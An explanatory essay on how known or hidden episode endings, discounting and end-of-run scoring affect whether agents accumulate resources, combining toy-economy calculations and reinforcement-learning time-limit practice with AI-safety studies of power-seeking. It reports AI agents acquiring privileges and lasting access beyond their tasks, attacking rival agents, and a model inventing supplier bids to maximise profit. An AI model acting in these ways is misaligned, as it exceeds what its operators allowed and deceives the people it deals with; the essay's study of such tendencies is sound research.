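# How episode endings, horizon length and discounting shape an agent's incentive to accumulate resources

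## Episodes, horizons and stored resources

Accumulation means adding to a stock of resources instead of spending it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much time an agent has left to use what it saves. A farmer, for example, has reason to keep part of the harvest as seed only if they think there may be another season. The same holds for any agent, meaning anything that chooses actions in an environment and gets rewards for the results. Examples include a program that learns by trial and error, a language model playing a resident of a simulated town, and the idealised saver of an economics textbook.

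Economists have long studied saving problems of this kind. These problems now matter to AI safety too, because researchers build simulated worlds to see whether AI agents gather resources without being told to. Every simulation has to end at some point, and where it ends changes what a sensible agent would do.

### Why researchers test for unprompted accumulation

Money helps with almost any goal. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued from examples like this that agents with very different goals would probably pursue the same intermediate aims, and AI safety researchers usually count acquiring resources among those aims. Bostrom's claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, relies on the distinction between instrumental and final value. A resource has instrumental value for what an agent can later get with it, and final value if the agent wants to hold it for its own sake or if somebody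 scores the agent on its holdings.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the thesis a mathematical form. They measured an agent's power in a given situation as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They then proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The agent's concern for the future matters to this result. In their worked example, where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the branch with more options is no more likely to be optimal for an agent that cares only about the next step, because the agent places no value on the later steps in which it could use those options.

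The theorem covers optimal behaviour, and Turner and colleagues left its extension to trained systems for later work. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the gap is wide. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that agents will actually pursue them. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His main target is the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, which no experiment on saving in a toy town could settle. But the distinction also applies to ordinary saving. Even if a reserve would be useful to an agent, we have to observe the agent to learn whether it will build one, and how large.

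One way to test a model for power-seeking is to ask it questions and have a second model judge whether the answers contain power-seeking reasoning. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a test of this type and acknowledges that such answers do not establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that the behaviour would persist in other contexts. A simulated world cannot reveal an internal goal either, but researchers can use one to observe what agents do when their choices have consequences.

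Here, a sandbox economy is a simulated world with resources, prices or trade that researchers build to observe how agents behave. (*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the phrase for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another.) Zhang and Shang (2026) argue in *AI Agent Economics* that a simulation which assigns buyers and sellers, or supplies a table of payoffs, can show how agents act within that scheme but cannot by itself show whether they would have formed economic relations without it. They therefore gave their agents work to do, a way to transfer energy and a way to vote, but prescribed no strategy.

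Masumori and Ikegami (2025) also used pared-down instructions in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* Their agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, lose two units of energy for each move and one for staying put, and die at zero. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but did not set survival as a goal, and the agents still foraged. In a version using only GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, reproduction required 150 units of energy. Most agents reproduced soon after reaching that level, while a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves. Masumori and Ikegami interpret their results as a sign that training on human text instils survival-oriented habits. That may be right, though the rule that agents die at zero energy is itself a strong hint about what to do. In another experiment, two starving agents could attack each other. GPT-4o attacked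 in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game.

### How an ending can spoil the test

If the agents in a sandbox economy spend everything they get, they may have no tendency to accumulate resources, or they may have known that the run was about to end. The test cannot distinguish these cases, because even an agent strongly inclined to build reserves would spend everything if it knew it would have no later chance to use them.

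The problem also arises outside simulated economies. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) placed seven leading models in charge of a Linux computer and looked for signs that they acquired resources, privileges or lasting access beyond what their tasks required. After correction for errors by the automated judges, the estimated rates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and the model could see the names of all the tasks from the start. A model working on the tenth task therefore had no later task in view for which a hidden key or a spare tool would be useful. Some conditions threatened the model with termination if too few tests passed by the end of the deployment, which gave it something to lose afterwards. Even so, low rates in such runs are mainly evidence about agents that have only a few tasks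 ahead of them and know when those tasks will end.

An experiment by Zhang and Shang comes close to removing the future use of a resource while leaving the resource in place. In their ordinary worlds, six agents start with 38 units of energy each, use 3 units a day, earn more by solving security puzzles, and drop out when they reach zero. In four further worlds, energy balances were still shown and agents could still transfer energy, but a balance no longer affected what an agent could do next. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to 1, and transfers that kept a struggling agent going fell from 12 to none. This suggests that agents handle a resource according to what it can still do for them, though the evidence on accumulation is only indirect because gifts and loans are not savings. Some acquisitive behaviour also continued after energy had stopped being useful, as agents still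 competed for work that earned it and made 36 promises about access to that work.

Holding on to resources is just as hard to interpret. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, ran a simulated Nepalese town with 100 language-model agents and gave 20 of them a windfall of 5,000 rupees. After 311 simulated hours, those agents still held 96.7% of the money. By two separate estimates they spent 3 to 4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50%. Regmi and colleagues call their agents savers, which fits the accounts but may imply more planning than the agents did. The balances would look the same if the agents had simply never got round to spending the money. Business owners in the same town set a price only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 tool calls, so agents there rarely used at least one of the economic actions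 available to them. If the agents had known when the run would end, and had wanted money only for what it buys, they would have had good reason to spend it before then.

### Episodes, returns and horizons

An episode is one run of an environment, from its starting state to the point after which no action or reward counts. It consists of steps, and in each step the agent observes its situation, acts, and may receive a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards. If the last step is T, the return that an agent standing at step t still has to play for is

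r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T),

where r(t+1) is the reward that follows its next action. Some tasks have no natural last step; lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, call them continuing tasks. For these the sum can grow without limit, and the usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

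The horizon is the number of steps over which outcomes count, and the remaining horizon is the number of those steps still to come. A low discount factor (γ) can also make an agent act as if the end were near. But the two should be kept distinct, because an experimenter can set the length of an episode exactly but has to infer a language model's discount factor, if it has one, from its choices.

Neither number is enough to predict an agent's behaviour unless we also know what the agent knows. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a two-state game. The agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it loses 1 point in every later step there. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump, which earns the point and avoids the penalty. An agent that can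 tell how much time remains learns to do this. If the game is longer than one step, an agent that cannot tell does best never to jump, even though the rules and the ending are the same.

The length of a run also limits what researchers can see, whatever the agents expect. In Regmi and colleagues' simulated town, the rank correlation between agents' wealth at the start and at the end (1 would mean that nobody changed places) was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after twelve and 0.752 after twenty-six. A study that stopped at two weeks would have shown almost no change in the ranking. The twelve-week figure comes from only four runs and the twenty-six-week figure from one, though every twelve-week run had a lower correlation than every two-week run.

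### Ends that belong to the task and cut-offs that do not

A simulated episode can end because the task defines an ending or because something outside the task stops it, and the code often does not distinguish the two. A football match ends after ninety minutes under its rules, so a team that is one goal down in the last minute rightly takes risks that would be foolish in the first. A camera crew leaving after twenty minutes gives the teams no such reason to play differently. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's widely used software library for reinforcement learning, calls an ending defined by the task termination and a stop for outside reasons truncation. The Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts a time limit as termination if it is inherent in the environment. Its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* gives, as an example of truncation, a limit on steps that helps to diversify the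 agent's experience.

Pardo and colleagues trained agents under both interpretations of the same time limit. In one small grid, one corner is worth 50 points and the opposite corner 20, each move loses 1 point, and the run stops after three steps. When the limit is part of the task, the trained agent heads for the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. When the limit is only a convenience, the learning method credits the agent with an estimate of what it would have earned after the cut-off, and the trained agent heads for the 50-point corner. If the run ends before it arrives, it has lost points on moves that earned nothing, which would look wasteful to an observer who saw only those three steps.

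When their simulated one-legged robot was rewarded for distance over a fixed period and could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward and fall at the end. With the other method, it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, although its training episodes lasted only 200.

Language-model agents usually meet a sandbox economy without having trained in it, so a cut-off can affect their choices only through what they read or guess about it. *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) describes a set of simulated businesses with an effectively unbounded horizon but evaluates models on them for 365 days. An agent that plans for an endless business has reason to keep investing on day 364, even though the proceeds will arrive after scoring has stopped. In one of the businesses, a vending operation, the score also gives resources final value, because the agent's stated goal is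 to maximise net worth, which counts cash, goods on hand and goods on order. Since the agent is told to build wealth, a high balance shows business skill but is little evidence of any unprompted tendency to accumulate.

### A toy economy

A model with one agent and one resource is enough to isolate the incentive. At each step the agent holds a stock w. It spends an amount c, which can be anything from nothing to the whole stock, and the remainder grows at a rate g. The next stock is therefore

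(1 + g)(w − c).

An agent with a stock of 100 spends 20 and keeps 80, which grows by 10% to 88 by the start of the next step. It cannot borrow, and growth is its only income.

This is a simplified version of a standard exercise in economics. In the basic form, presented in QuantEcon's online lecture *Optimal Savings I*, a person has a cake that never grows and must decide how much to eat today and how much to save. In QuantEcon's *Cake Eating III*, the cake is more like a harvest, which grows back if the owner saves some of the seed but varies randomly from year to year. The toy economy keeps the regrowth, at a constant rate, and drops the randomness. Both lectures assume an endless future. *The Cake-Eating Problem*, a set of course notes, covers the version with a last day and points out that the optimal growth models of modern macroeconomics share its basic structure.

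The agent earns reward only by spending its stock. In the basic version of the model, whatever remains after the last step is worth nothing, so the stock has only instrumental value. Variants of the model may assign a value to what remains.

The reward for spending c units in a step follows one of two rules. Under the linear rule, the reward is c, so the hundredth unit spent in a step is worth as much as the first. Under the logarithmic rule, the reward is the natural logarithm, ln c, and each further unit is worth less than the one before. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while going from 10 to 11 adds about 0.10. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it gives the agent a motive to spread its spending over time. The logarithmic rule also gives the agent a strong reason to spend something in every step, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero.

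The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two plans. Take an episode of three steps with a starting stock of 100, growth of 10% and no discounting:

| Plan | Spent in step 1 | Spent in step 2 | Spent in step 3 | Return, linear rule | Return, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend late | 20 | 20 | 74.8 | 114.8 | 10.31 |
| Spend early | 40 | 40 | 28.6 | 108.6 | 10.73 |

The late spender does better under the linear rule because more of its stock had time to grow. Under the logarithmic rule, the early spender does better despite spending less in total, because it spread its spending more evenly. Neither plan is optimal under either rule, but both finish with a stock of zero. An agent that kept 10 units back at the third step would earn the same reward as if it had thrown them away.

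## What a single agent saves when the last step is known

An agent that knows when its episode will end can work out its whole plan in advance. The standard method is backward induction. The agent solves the last step first, because that is the only step where it can ignore the future. It then works back to the start one step at a time, treating every later choice as settled.

### Solving the toy economy from the end

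In the toy economy with ten steps, the agent starts with a stock of 100, and whatever it does not spend grows by 10%. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Anything left after step 10 is worth nothing, so the agent spends its whole stock at step 10 under either reward rule.

Start with the linear rule, where a unit spent always earns a reward of 1. At step 9 the agent can spend a unit for 1, or keep it and spend 1.1 units at step 10. It keeps everything. At step 8 a unit kept becomes 1.1 units at step 9, and the agent already knows that each of those will bring 1.1, so waiting is worth 1.21. Waiting wins at every earlier step for the same reason. The agent invests nine times in a row and then spends

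100 × 1.1⁹ ≈ 235.8

at the last step.

The logarithmic rule takes slightly more work. At step 9, with a stock of w, the agent chooses its spending c to make

ln c + ln(1.1(w − c))

as large as possible. The second term equals ln 1.1 + ln(w − c), so growth adds a fixed amount that no choice can change. The agent only has to divide w between two steps, and because each further unit in a step is worth less than the one before, it does best to divide it equally. It spends half.

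Now suppose n steps are left, counting the present one. The best the agent can do from the next step on turns out to be (n − 1) times the logarithm of its next stock, plus a constant. So it maximises

ln c + (n − 1) ln(w − c),

and setting the derivative to zero gives c = w/n. The agent spends a tenth of its stock at step 1, a ninth of what it then has at step 2, an eighth at step 3, and everything at step 10.

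| Step | Stock, linear rule | Spent, linear rule | Stock, logarithmic rule | Share spent | Spent, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | 1/10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 110.0 | 0 | 99.0 | 1/9 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 121.0 | 0 | 96.8 | 1/8 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 133.1 | 0 | 93.2 | 1/7 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 146.4 | 0 | 87.8 | 1/6 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 161.1 | 0 | 80.5 | 1/5 | 16.1 |
| 7 | 177.2 | 0 | 70.9 | 1/4 | 17.7 |
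| 8 | 194.9 | 0 | 58.5 | 1/3 | 19.5 |
| 9 | 214.4 | 0 | 42.9 | 1/2 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 235.8 | 235.8 | 23.6 | all | 23.6 |

The same method improves on both plans in the earlier three-step example. Under the linear rule the best plan spends 121 units at the third step. Under the logarithmic rule it spends 33.3, then 36.7, then 40.3, for a return of 10.81.

The two agents save for different reasons. Under the linear rule, the agent saves only because the stock grows. With no growth, any timing of its spending would be equally good, and if the stock shrank, it would spend everything at once. Under the logarithmic rule, the growth rate does not affect the share of its stock that the agent saves. Even with no growth, it would keep 90 of its 100 units at step 1, because it needs something to spend in each of the nine steps that follow.

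The logarithmic agent saves 90% of its stock at step 1, yet the stock falls at every step of the episode. A researcher who measured accumulation by whether balances rise would wrongly conclude that this agent does not accumulate, although it saves exactly as much as it should. With n steps left, counting the present one, the stock grows only if 1.1 × (1 − 1/n) is greater than 1, which requires n to be more than 11. In an episode of 20 steps, the same agent builds its stock from 100 to about 130 by step 10, holds it there for one step and then runs it down.

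It is tempting to carry the result for step 10 backwards. If saving is pointless at the last step, perhaps it is pointless at the step before, and so on to the beginning. But saving is pointless at step 10 only because no step follows. A step does follow step 9, and the agent will spend there whatever it has kept. Under the linear rule, a unit of stock is worth 1 at step 10, 1.1 at step 9 and 2.36 at step 1, so the value of holding resources increases as we move away from the end. A known end makes saving worthless at the last step, and it does not make saving worthless in the episode as a whole. (Cooperation among several agents can unravel all the way back from a known end, but that depends on how they respond to one another.)

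### The end phase

The agent in the toy economy can spend its stock whenever it likes, but many resources tie up what the agent puts into them. Suppose a machine costs 10 units, yields 2 units in every later step and cannot be resold. Suppose also that reward is linear and that idle money does not grow.

If five steps remain after the purchase, the agent gets its 10 units back and gains nothing. If six remain, it gets 12. So buying the machine is worthwhile only when at least six steps are still to come. The last good step to buy it is step 4 in an episode of 10 steps and step 994 in an episode of 1,000.

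The end phase is the last part of an episode with a known end, when too few steps remain for an investment to return what was put into it. For this machine it lasts six steps in both episodes, which is 60% of the short episode and 0.6% of the long one. Making the episode longer adds steps in which buying is worthwhile but doesn't change the length of the end phase.

The length of the end phase depends on the investment and on what else the agent could do with the money. If idle money grows by 10% a step, as in the toy economy, the machine has to beat that growth. Ten units left idle for seven steps become 19.5, while seven payments of 2, each growing from the moment it arrives, come to 19.0. At eight steps the machine moves ahead, with 22.9 against 21.4. The agent should therefore buy only if at least eight steps remain, so the last good moment to buy in the ten-step episode shifts earlier,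 to step 2. A machine that costs 100 and yields 2 a step would need 51 steps to make a profit even if idle money did not grow, so the end phase covers the entire ten-step episode and the agent should never buy it.

A researcher needs to compare the payback times of the available investments with the length of the run before taking a lack of investment as a lack of acquisitiveness. Investment during the end phase is more informative. An agent that knows when the last step comes and still buys machines in that phase is making a loss, unless its score counts what it holds at the end. It may value the machines for their own sake or it may be planning badly, and the purchases alone don't show which.

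### Turnpike theorems

In many long plans, the ending affects the best choices only near the end. *Dissipativity and optimal control* (Grüne, 2021) traces this observation to work by Frank Ramsey and John von Neumann in the 1920s and 1930s. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named it after the turnpike, an American toll motorway, in the 1950s, while studying how an economy should build up capital. They compared the economy to a car on a trip. If the trip is long enough, the driver should get onto the turnpike, cover most of the distance there and leave it close to the destination, even if this adds some mileage at either end. If the start and the destination are close together, the best route may never touch the turnpike.

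One of Grüne's examples resembles the toy economy but has diminishing returns. An investment of x returns 5x^0.34 one step later. The agent divides the proceeds between spending and new investment, and its reward is the logarithm of what it spends. Constant spending is highest when investment stays at about 2.23. Below that level an extra unit invested returns more than one unit, and above it less. Grüne computed the best plans for horizons from 5 to 19 steps. In all of them, investment moved towards 2.23, stayed close to it and fell to zero at the end. Longer horizons did not increase the number of steps spent away from that level.

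In this example, the end of the plan has little effect on the agent's choices until the last few steps. Backward induction, ignoring a tiny minimum investment in Grüne's version, shows that the agent reinvests about 34% of its proceeds until the last four steps, when it reinvests 33.1%, 31.3%, 25.4% and then nothing. These figures are the same whether the plan has ten steps or a thousand.

Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, survey the mathematics and give a precise form of the result. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance between the best path and the steady state is at most

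C (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))).

The first term shrinks over time, and the second grows as the end approaches. The constant C depends on how far the starting and finishing points are from the steady state, but neither C nor the rate ν depends on the length of the plan. If ν is 1, for example, the second term is still below 1% of C five units of time before the end.

Trélat and Zuazua prove this for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, provided the plan is long enough. Their result for nonlinear problems is local, so it does not cover every starting point. The overview *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) divides a typical path into an entry arc, a turnpike arc and a leaving arc, and notes that the formal definitions do not require a leaving arc. Grüne's survey explains that a path may leave the steady state either because the problem prescribes a different finishing point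 or because leaving improves the total. The second reason applies in the investment example, because money the agent has not spent by the end brings no reward.

A leaving arc can also consist of neglect. In Grüne's other example, a quantity doubles at every step unless a controller corrects it. The controller must keep it between −2 and 2, and each correction incurs a penalty equal to the square of its size. Under the best plan, the controller holds the quantity near zero for most of the time and stops correcting it towards the end, once it can no longer leave that range before time runs out. An agent that owned a machine would have the same reason to stop repairing it near the end.

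The toy economy has no steady level because its maximum growth rate stays at 10% a step however large the stock gets. The fast road there is a path of continued growth, much as in the model Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow had in mind. With 100 steps left, the logarithmic agent spends so little of its stock that the stock grows by 8.9% a step, close to the maximum. With 20 steps left the stock grows by 4.5%, and with 11 left it stays the same size.

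Researchers who want to observe accumulation in a sandbox economy may not need to hide the ending from the agents. If the run is long compared with the payback times of investments in it, the middle should look much as it would in an economy with no end, at least for agents that plan well. In a short run, the agents may spend nearly all their time moving toward the turnpike and then away from it.

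### Agents that cannot see the remaining time

Backward induction requires the agent to know which step it is on. Optimal control theorists have always assumed that it does. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, many standard test environments stopped after a fixed number of steps without showing the agent the current step. D. Harada pointed out in 1997 that time is important in such problems, but researchers largely overlooked this until Pardo and colleagues set out the consequences in 2018.

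In the Last Moment problem, a two-state game, an agent without a clock cannot tell which step is the last, so it cannot wait until then to jump. The paper concludes that such an agent should never jump, which is true for games of three or more steps but not for a two-step game. With two steps, jumping at the first earns nothing overall and jumping at the second earns 1 point, so an agent that tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to jump would average a quarter of a point.

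In the Queue of Cars problem, the number of steps left affects how much risk the agent should take. The agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns 1 point if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80% but carries a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, overtaking is better, at 80% against 50%. With two steps left, the agent can stay in the queue first and overtake only if it hasn't moved forward, which succeeds 90% of the time. Overtaking at both steps succeeds 88% of the time, assuming the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases. So the agent should stay in the queue while it has time and risk overtaking when time runs short.

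Pardo and colleagues trained agents on this problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. They gave one version the time remaining as an extra input, and it learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time left and the distance to the exit. The standard version could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, which varied with the random seed used in training.

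Pardo and colleagues then compared the two versions on 19 simulated control tasks, most limited to 1,000 steps. Agents with a clock did better on many of the tasks and learned more steadily. With a discount factor of 0.99, the standard agents kept pace at first on some tasks but later stopped improving. The researchers explain that a better robot falls less often, so it reaches the time limit more often and then receives very different returns from situations that look the same. With no discounting, the standard agents often failed badly.

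The reason is that these agents keep an estimate of the future reward available from each state and adjust it after every step. The same state leads to further rewards in the middle of an episode but to none at the time limit. An agent with no clock has to store one estimate for both cases, which ends up somewhere in between. In a pole-balancing task, the agent with a clock learned that the value of a balanced pole declines as the limit approaches, while the agent without one learned a constant value.

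The average also depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent spends a whole episode in one state, each step there has a 1-in-T chance of being the last, but if it always leaves that state at once, the episode never ends there. An end that is fixed in advance but hidden from the agent therefore appears random to it, with odds that change with its behaviour.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to end the episode with a leap that Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". Falling afterwards did not reduce its reward because the episode was over. In the terms of the toy economy, it ran its balance down to zero. Without a clock but with the same 300-step limit, it did not learn the leap. With neither a clock nor discounting, it learned to stand still and collect the small bonus for staying upright.

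A failure in the small grid with two goals is more relevant to accumulation. An agent with no clock, trained to treat the three-step limit as a real ending, always set off for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. During training it had learned that the cells next to the goals were worth 49 and 19 points, and this raised its estimates for cells too far away to reach a goal in time. From those cells, it incurred a penalty for every move and earned no reward. An agent trained this way in a sandbox economy might keep investing through the end phase, and an observer could easily mistake the effect of lacking a clock for a desire to hold assets.

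### Valuing a cut-off as if the run went on

When episodes are kept short only for convenience in training, showing the agent a clock would be a mistake, because it would learn to exploit an ending that isn't part of the task. For this case, Pardo and colleagues proposed partial-episode bootstrapping, which values the state at the cut-off as if the episode had continued.

Bootstrapping means using one estimate to improve another. After each step, the learning algorithm moves its estimate for the state the agent was in towards a target. Write r for the reward just received, s′ for the state the agent has reached and v(s′) for the current estimate of the future reward from there. The update rule sets the target to

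- r, if the task itself has ended
- r + γ v(s′), in every other case, including when time has run out.

When an agent has a clock and faces a real time limit, its target is r at every ending, and its estimate v takes the remaining time as a second input.

Suppose the agent in the toy economy reaches step 10 with a stock of 100 under the linear rule, and γ is 0.99. It spends 50 and keeps 50, which grows to 55. If step 10 is a real ending, the target is 50, half of what the agent would have earned by spending everything. If step 10 is only a cut-off, the algorithm adds the estimated value of a stock of 55. Even if that estimate counts only what the agent would get by spending the stock at once, the target is 50 + 0.99 × 55, or about 104. The agent then learns that saving at step 10 was the better choice, although the episode stops before it can spend what it saved.

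With this method, Hopper hopped for a million steps, about two hours of simulated time, and stopped only because the evaluation ended. The paper's introduction gives the training episodes as 200 steps long, but its description of the experiment gives 300. Either way, the robot kept going for thousands of times longer than any run it had experienced. The method clearly outperformed standard PPO, which Pardo and colleagues also trained with 1,000-step episodes for comparison. They found a similar advantage in a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and the evaluation lasted 1,000.

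So the length of an agent's training episodes does not show how far ahead it has learned to plan. The treatment of the cut-off can matter more. An agent trained only on short episodes will not necessarily run down its resources after a similar number of steps.

Pardo and colleagues point out that the method works only if the estimates beyond the cut-off are reliable. The agent needs to have visited such states, so they recommend varying the starting states. A hopping robot is a favourable case, because one hop looks much like the next. The value of wealth is harder to estimate. If every run of an economy begins with a stock of 100 and stops after ten steps, no agent has ever held 1,000 units, so its estimate of their value is a guess.

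They also explain why many agents without a clock had done reasonably well. Some time limits are so long that the agents rarely reach them, and heavy discounting reduces the confusion. In other tasks the agent can infer the time from something else it observes, such as the distance it has covered. An agent could likewise infer the time from a growing bank balance.

### What training software does now

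The older Gym library, which Gymnasium replaced, reported every ending with a single signal called "done". It gave the reason for the ending in a separate field, which many programmers did not know they needed to read. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on one popular algorithm and found that only one handled time limits correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym split the signal into two, one for termination and one for truncation. The Foundation rejected designs that would have let old programs run unchanged, because programmers would then have had no prompt to correct the error.

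Gymnasium kept separate signals for termination and truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice between them with a racing car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car can cross the line on a course that would lead to a crash moments later. If it is a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which is somewhat slower but keeps it on the road.

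*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Pardo and colleagues' rule as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. The rule is also built into *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training code, which assigns a value of zero to whatever follows a termination and accepts an estimate for whatever follows a truncation.

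The rule can still be awkward to apply because simulators often reset themselves the moment an episode ends, so the next observation the learning algorithm receives belongs to a new episode. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on training legged robots, therefore saves the state from just before the reset. With PPO, estimating that state's value immediately is enough, since the algorithm soon discards the data. Algorithms that reuse old data have to store the state and re-estimate its value each time they reuse it, because the estimates change during training.

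*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the simulation running past the official episode limit until discounting makes the missing rewards negligible. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, 459 extra steps are enough to bring their discounted total below 1 point.

These conventions determine whether agents trained in a sandbox economy learn to spend down their resources. Gymnasium's standard way of setting a step limit produces a truncation. With correct training code, an agent in a ten-step economy built this way learns to act as if the economy had no end, and it will still be saving at step 10. To get the spending plans in the table above, the developer has to report step 10 as a termination and let the agent see the time. The Farama Foundation's guidance requires both for tasks with a built-in limit, and Gymnasium includes a component that adds the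 current step number to the agent's observations. Pardo and colleagues note that the elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes. If the limit varies from run to run, the agent needs to see how much time is left.

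## Whether leftover resources count at the end

So far, anything the agent in the toy economy holds after its last step has been worth nothing. Many tests of language-model agents instead give the agent a business to run and score it on what it owns when the run stops. Counting leftover resources changes the best plan and what a researcher can learn from a large balance.

### Three ways to score an episode

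A spending rule rewards the agent only for what it spends. A holdings rule rewards it only for the stock that remains at the end. A salvage rule rewards spending but also gives leftovers some value, often less than the agent would have earned by spending them. (In accounting, "salvage value" is the price that worn-out equipment would fetch.) The table shows the best plan under each rule in the ten-step toy economy, where the stock starts at 100 and grows by 10% a step. Leftovers are valued at step 10, without further growth.

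| Scoring rule | Spent at step 1 | Stock at step 10 | Spent at step 10 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, linear | 0 | 235.8 | 235.8 | 0 |
| Spending, logarithmic | 10.0 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| Holdings | 0 | 235.8 | 0 | 235.8 |
| Salvage, linear (0.9 for each unit left) | 0 | 235.8 | 235.8 | 0 |
| Salvage, logarithmic (ln of the amount left) | 9.1 | 42.9 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

Under the holdings rule, spending can only lower the score, so the agent never spends. Accumulation is the assigned goal, as in EcoGym's vending business, so the final balance is not evidence that the agent tends to accumulate resources unprompted. Earlier balances aren't evidence of this either, because an agent that saves in order to spend under the linear rule holds the same stock at every step up to the tenth. At that step it spends the stock, while the agent under the holdings rule keeps it.

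The agent with logarithmic salvage treats its leftovers like one more step of spending. At step 10 it makes

ln c + ln(w − c)

as large as possible, so it spends half its stock. Working backwards, it spends a third at step 9 and an eleventh at step 1. An agent with no interest in leftovers would spend the same shares if it expected an eleventh step. From the accounts alone, a researcher could not tell whether the agent cares about what it leaves behind or thinks the episode will go on.

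A salvage value also shortens the end phase. The earlier machine, which costs 10 units and yields 2 in every later step, needs six steps to make a profit if it is worthless at the end and idle money does not grow. If the machine counts for 5 units in the final score, three steps are enough. If it counts for its full purchase price, one step is enough, and buying it at the last step does not lower the score.

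### Unsold stock in Vending-Bench

The last of these cases resembles the scoring in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, orders goods by email and sets prices. Its score is its net worth, which counts cash in hand, money still in the machine, and unsold goods at the wholesale price.

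In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a supplier for 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each. If the run had stopped just after the delivery, the agent would have had $117 less in cash and $117 more in stock, so the purchase would not have changed its score.

In that run the agent let goods pile up in storage because it ordered new ones instead of refilling the machine from its stock. Backlund and Petersson attribute this to some degree of mismanagement. As the winning run, it must have had a net worth of at least $2,218, the model's average over five runs, but it had no more than $500 in cash. Goods and uncollected takings therefore made up over three quarters of its score. Only one of the ten runs by the two strongest models finished with more than $500 in cash, and that run, a different one, would have ranked first by cash.

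Vending-Bench 2 does rank by cash. Its headline score is the bank balance at the end of a simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results. Unsold goods add nothing to the score. The agent that ordered the Red Bull still had 46 units and was selling six or seven a day, so it needed about sixteen days to sell everything. Under the new rule, an agent should place smaller orders in the last weeks of the year and eventually stop ordering.

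The fixed year also makes the end easier to anticipate. The original version stopped after 2,000 messages, so an agent that did more each day got through fewer days and could not work out from the date alone how much time was left.

The prompt for Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model averaged a record $11,182 and made up bids from suppliers. The invented bids are a worrying sign of what the model will do to reach a goal, but the prompt set that goal.

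### Cash on day 500

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) applies a cash-only rule to a more complex business. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Each simulated week it can take any number of actions through 34 software tools for pricing, advertising, product development, customer support and negotiations with large clients. It can also search 19 database tables, but it cannot see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay. The run stops early if cash falls below zero.

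Only cash counts toward the score on day 500. A good product, a strong reputation and loyal customers contribute only through the money they have already brought in. So the best plan is to build these assets and then, at some point, stop paying for their upkeep.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. Three models finished their best run with more than they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $12.63 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.40 million. Nine more completed at least one run with less than $1 million, and four went bankrupt every time. A simple program with fixed prices and spending levels made $15.76 million, more than any model. The comparison somewhat favors the program, since the researchers tried 24 settings and reported the best one on the same random seed used for the models.

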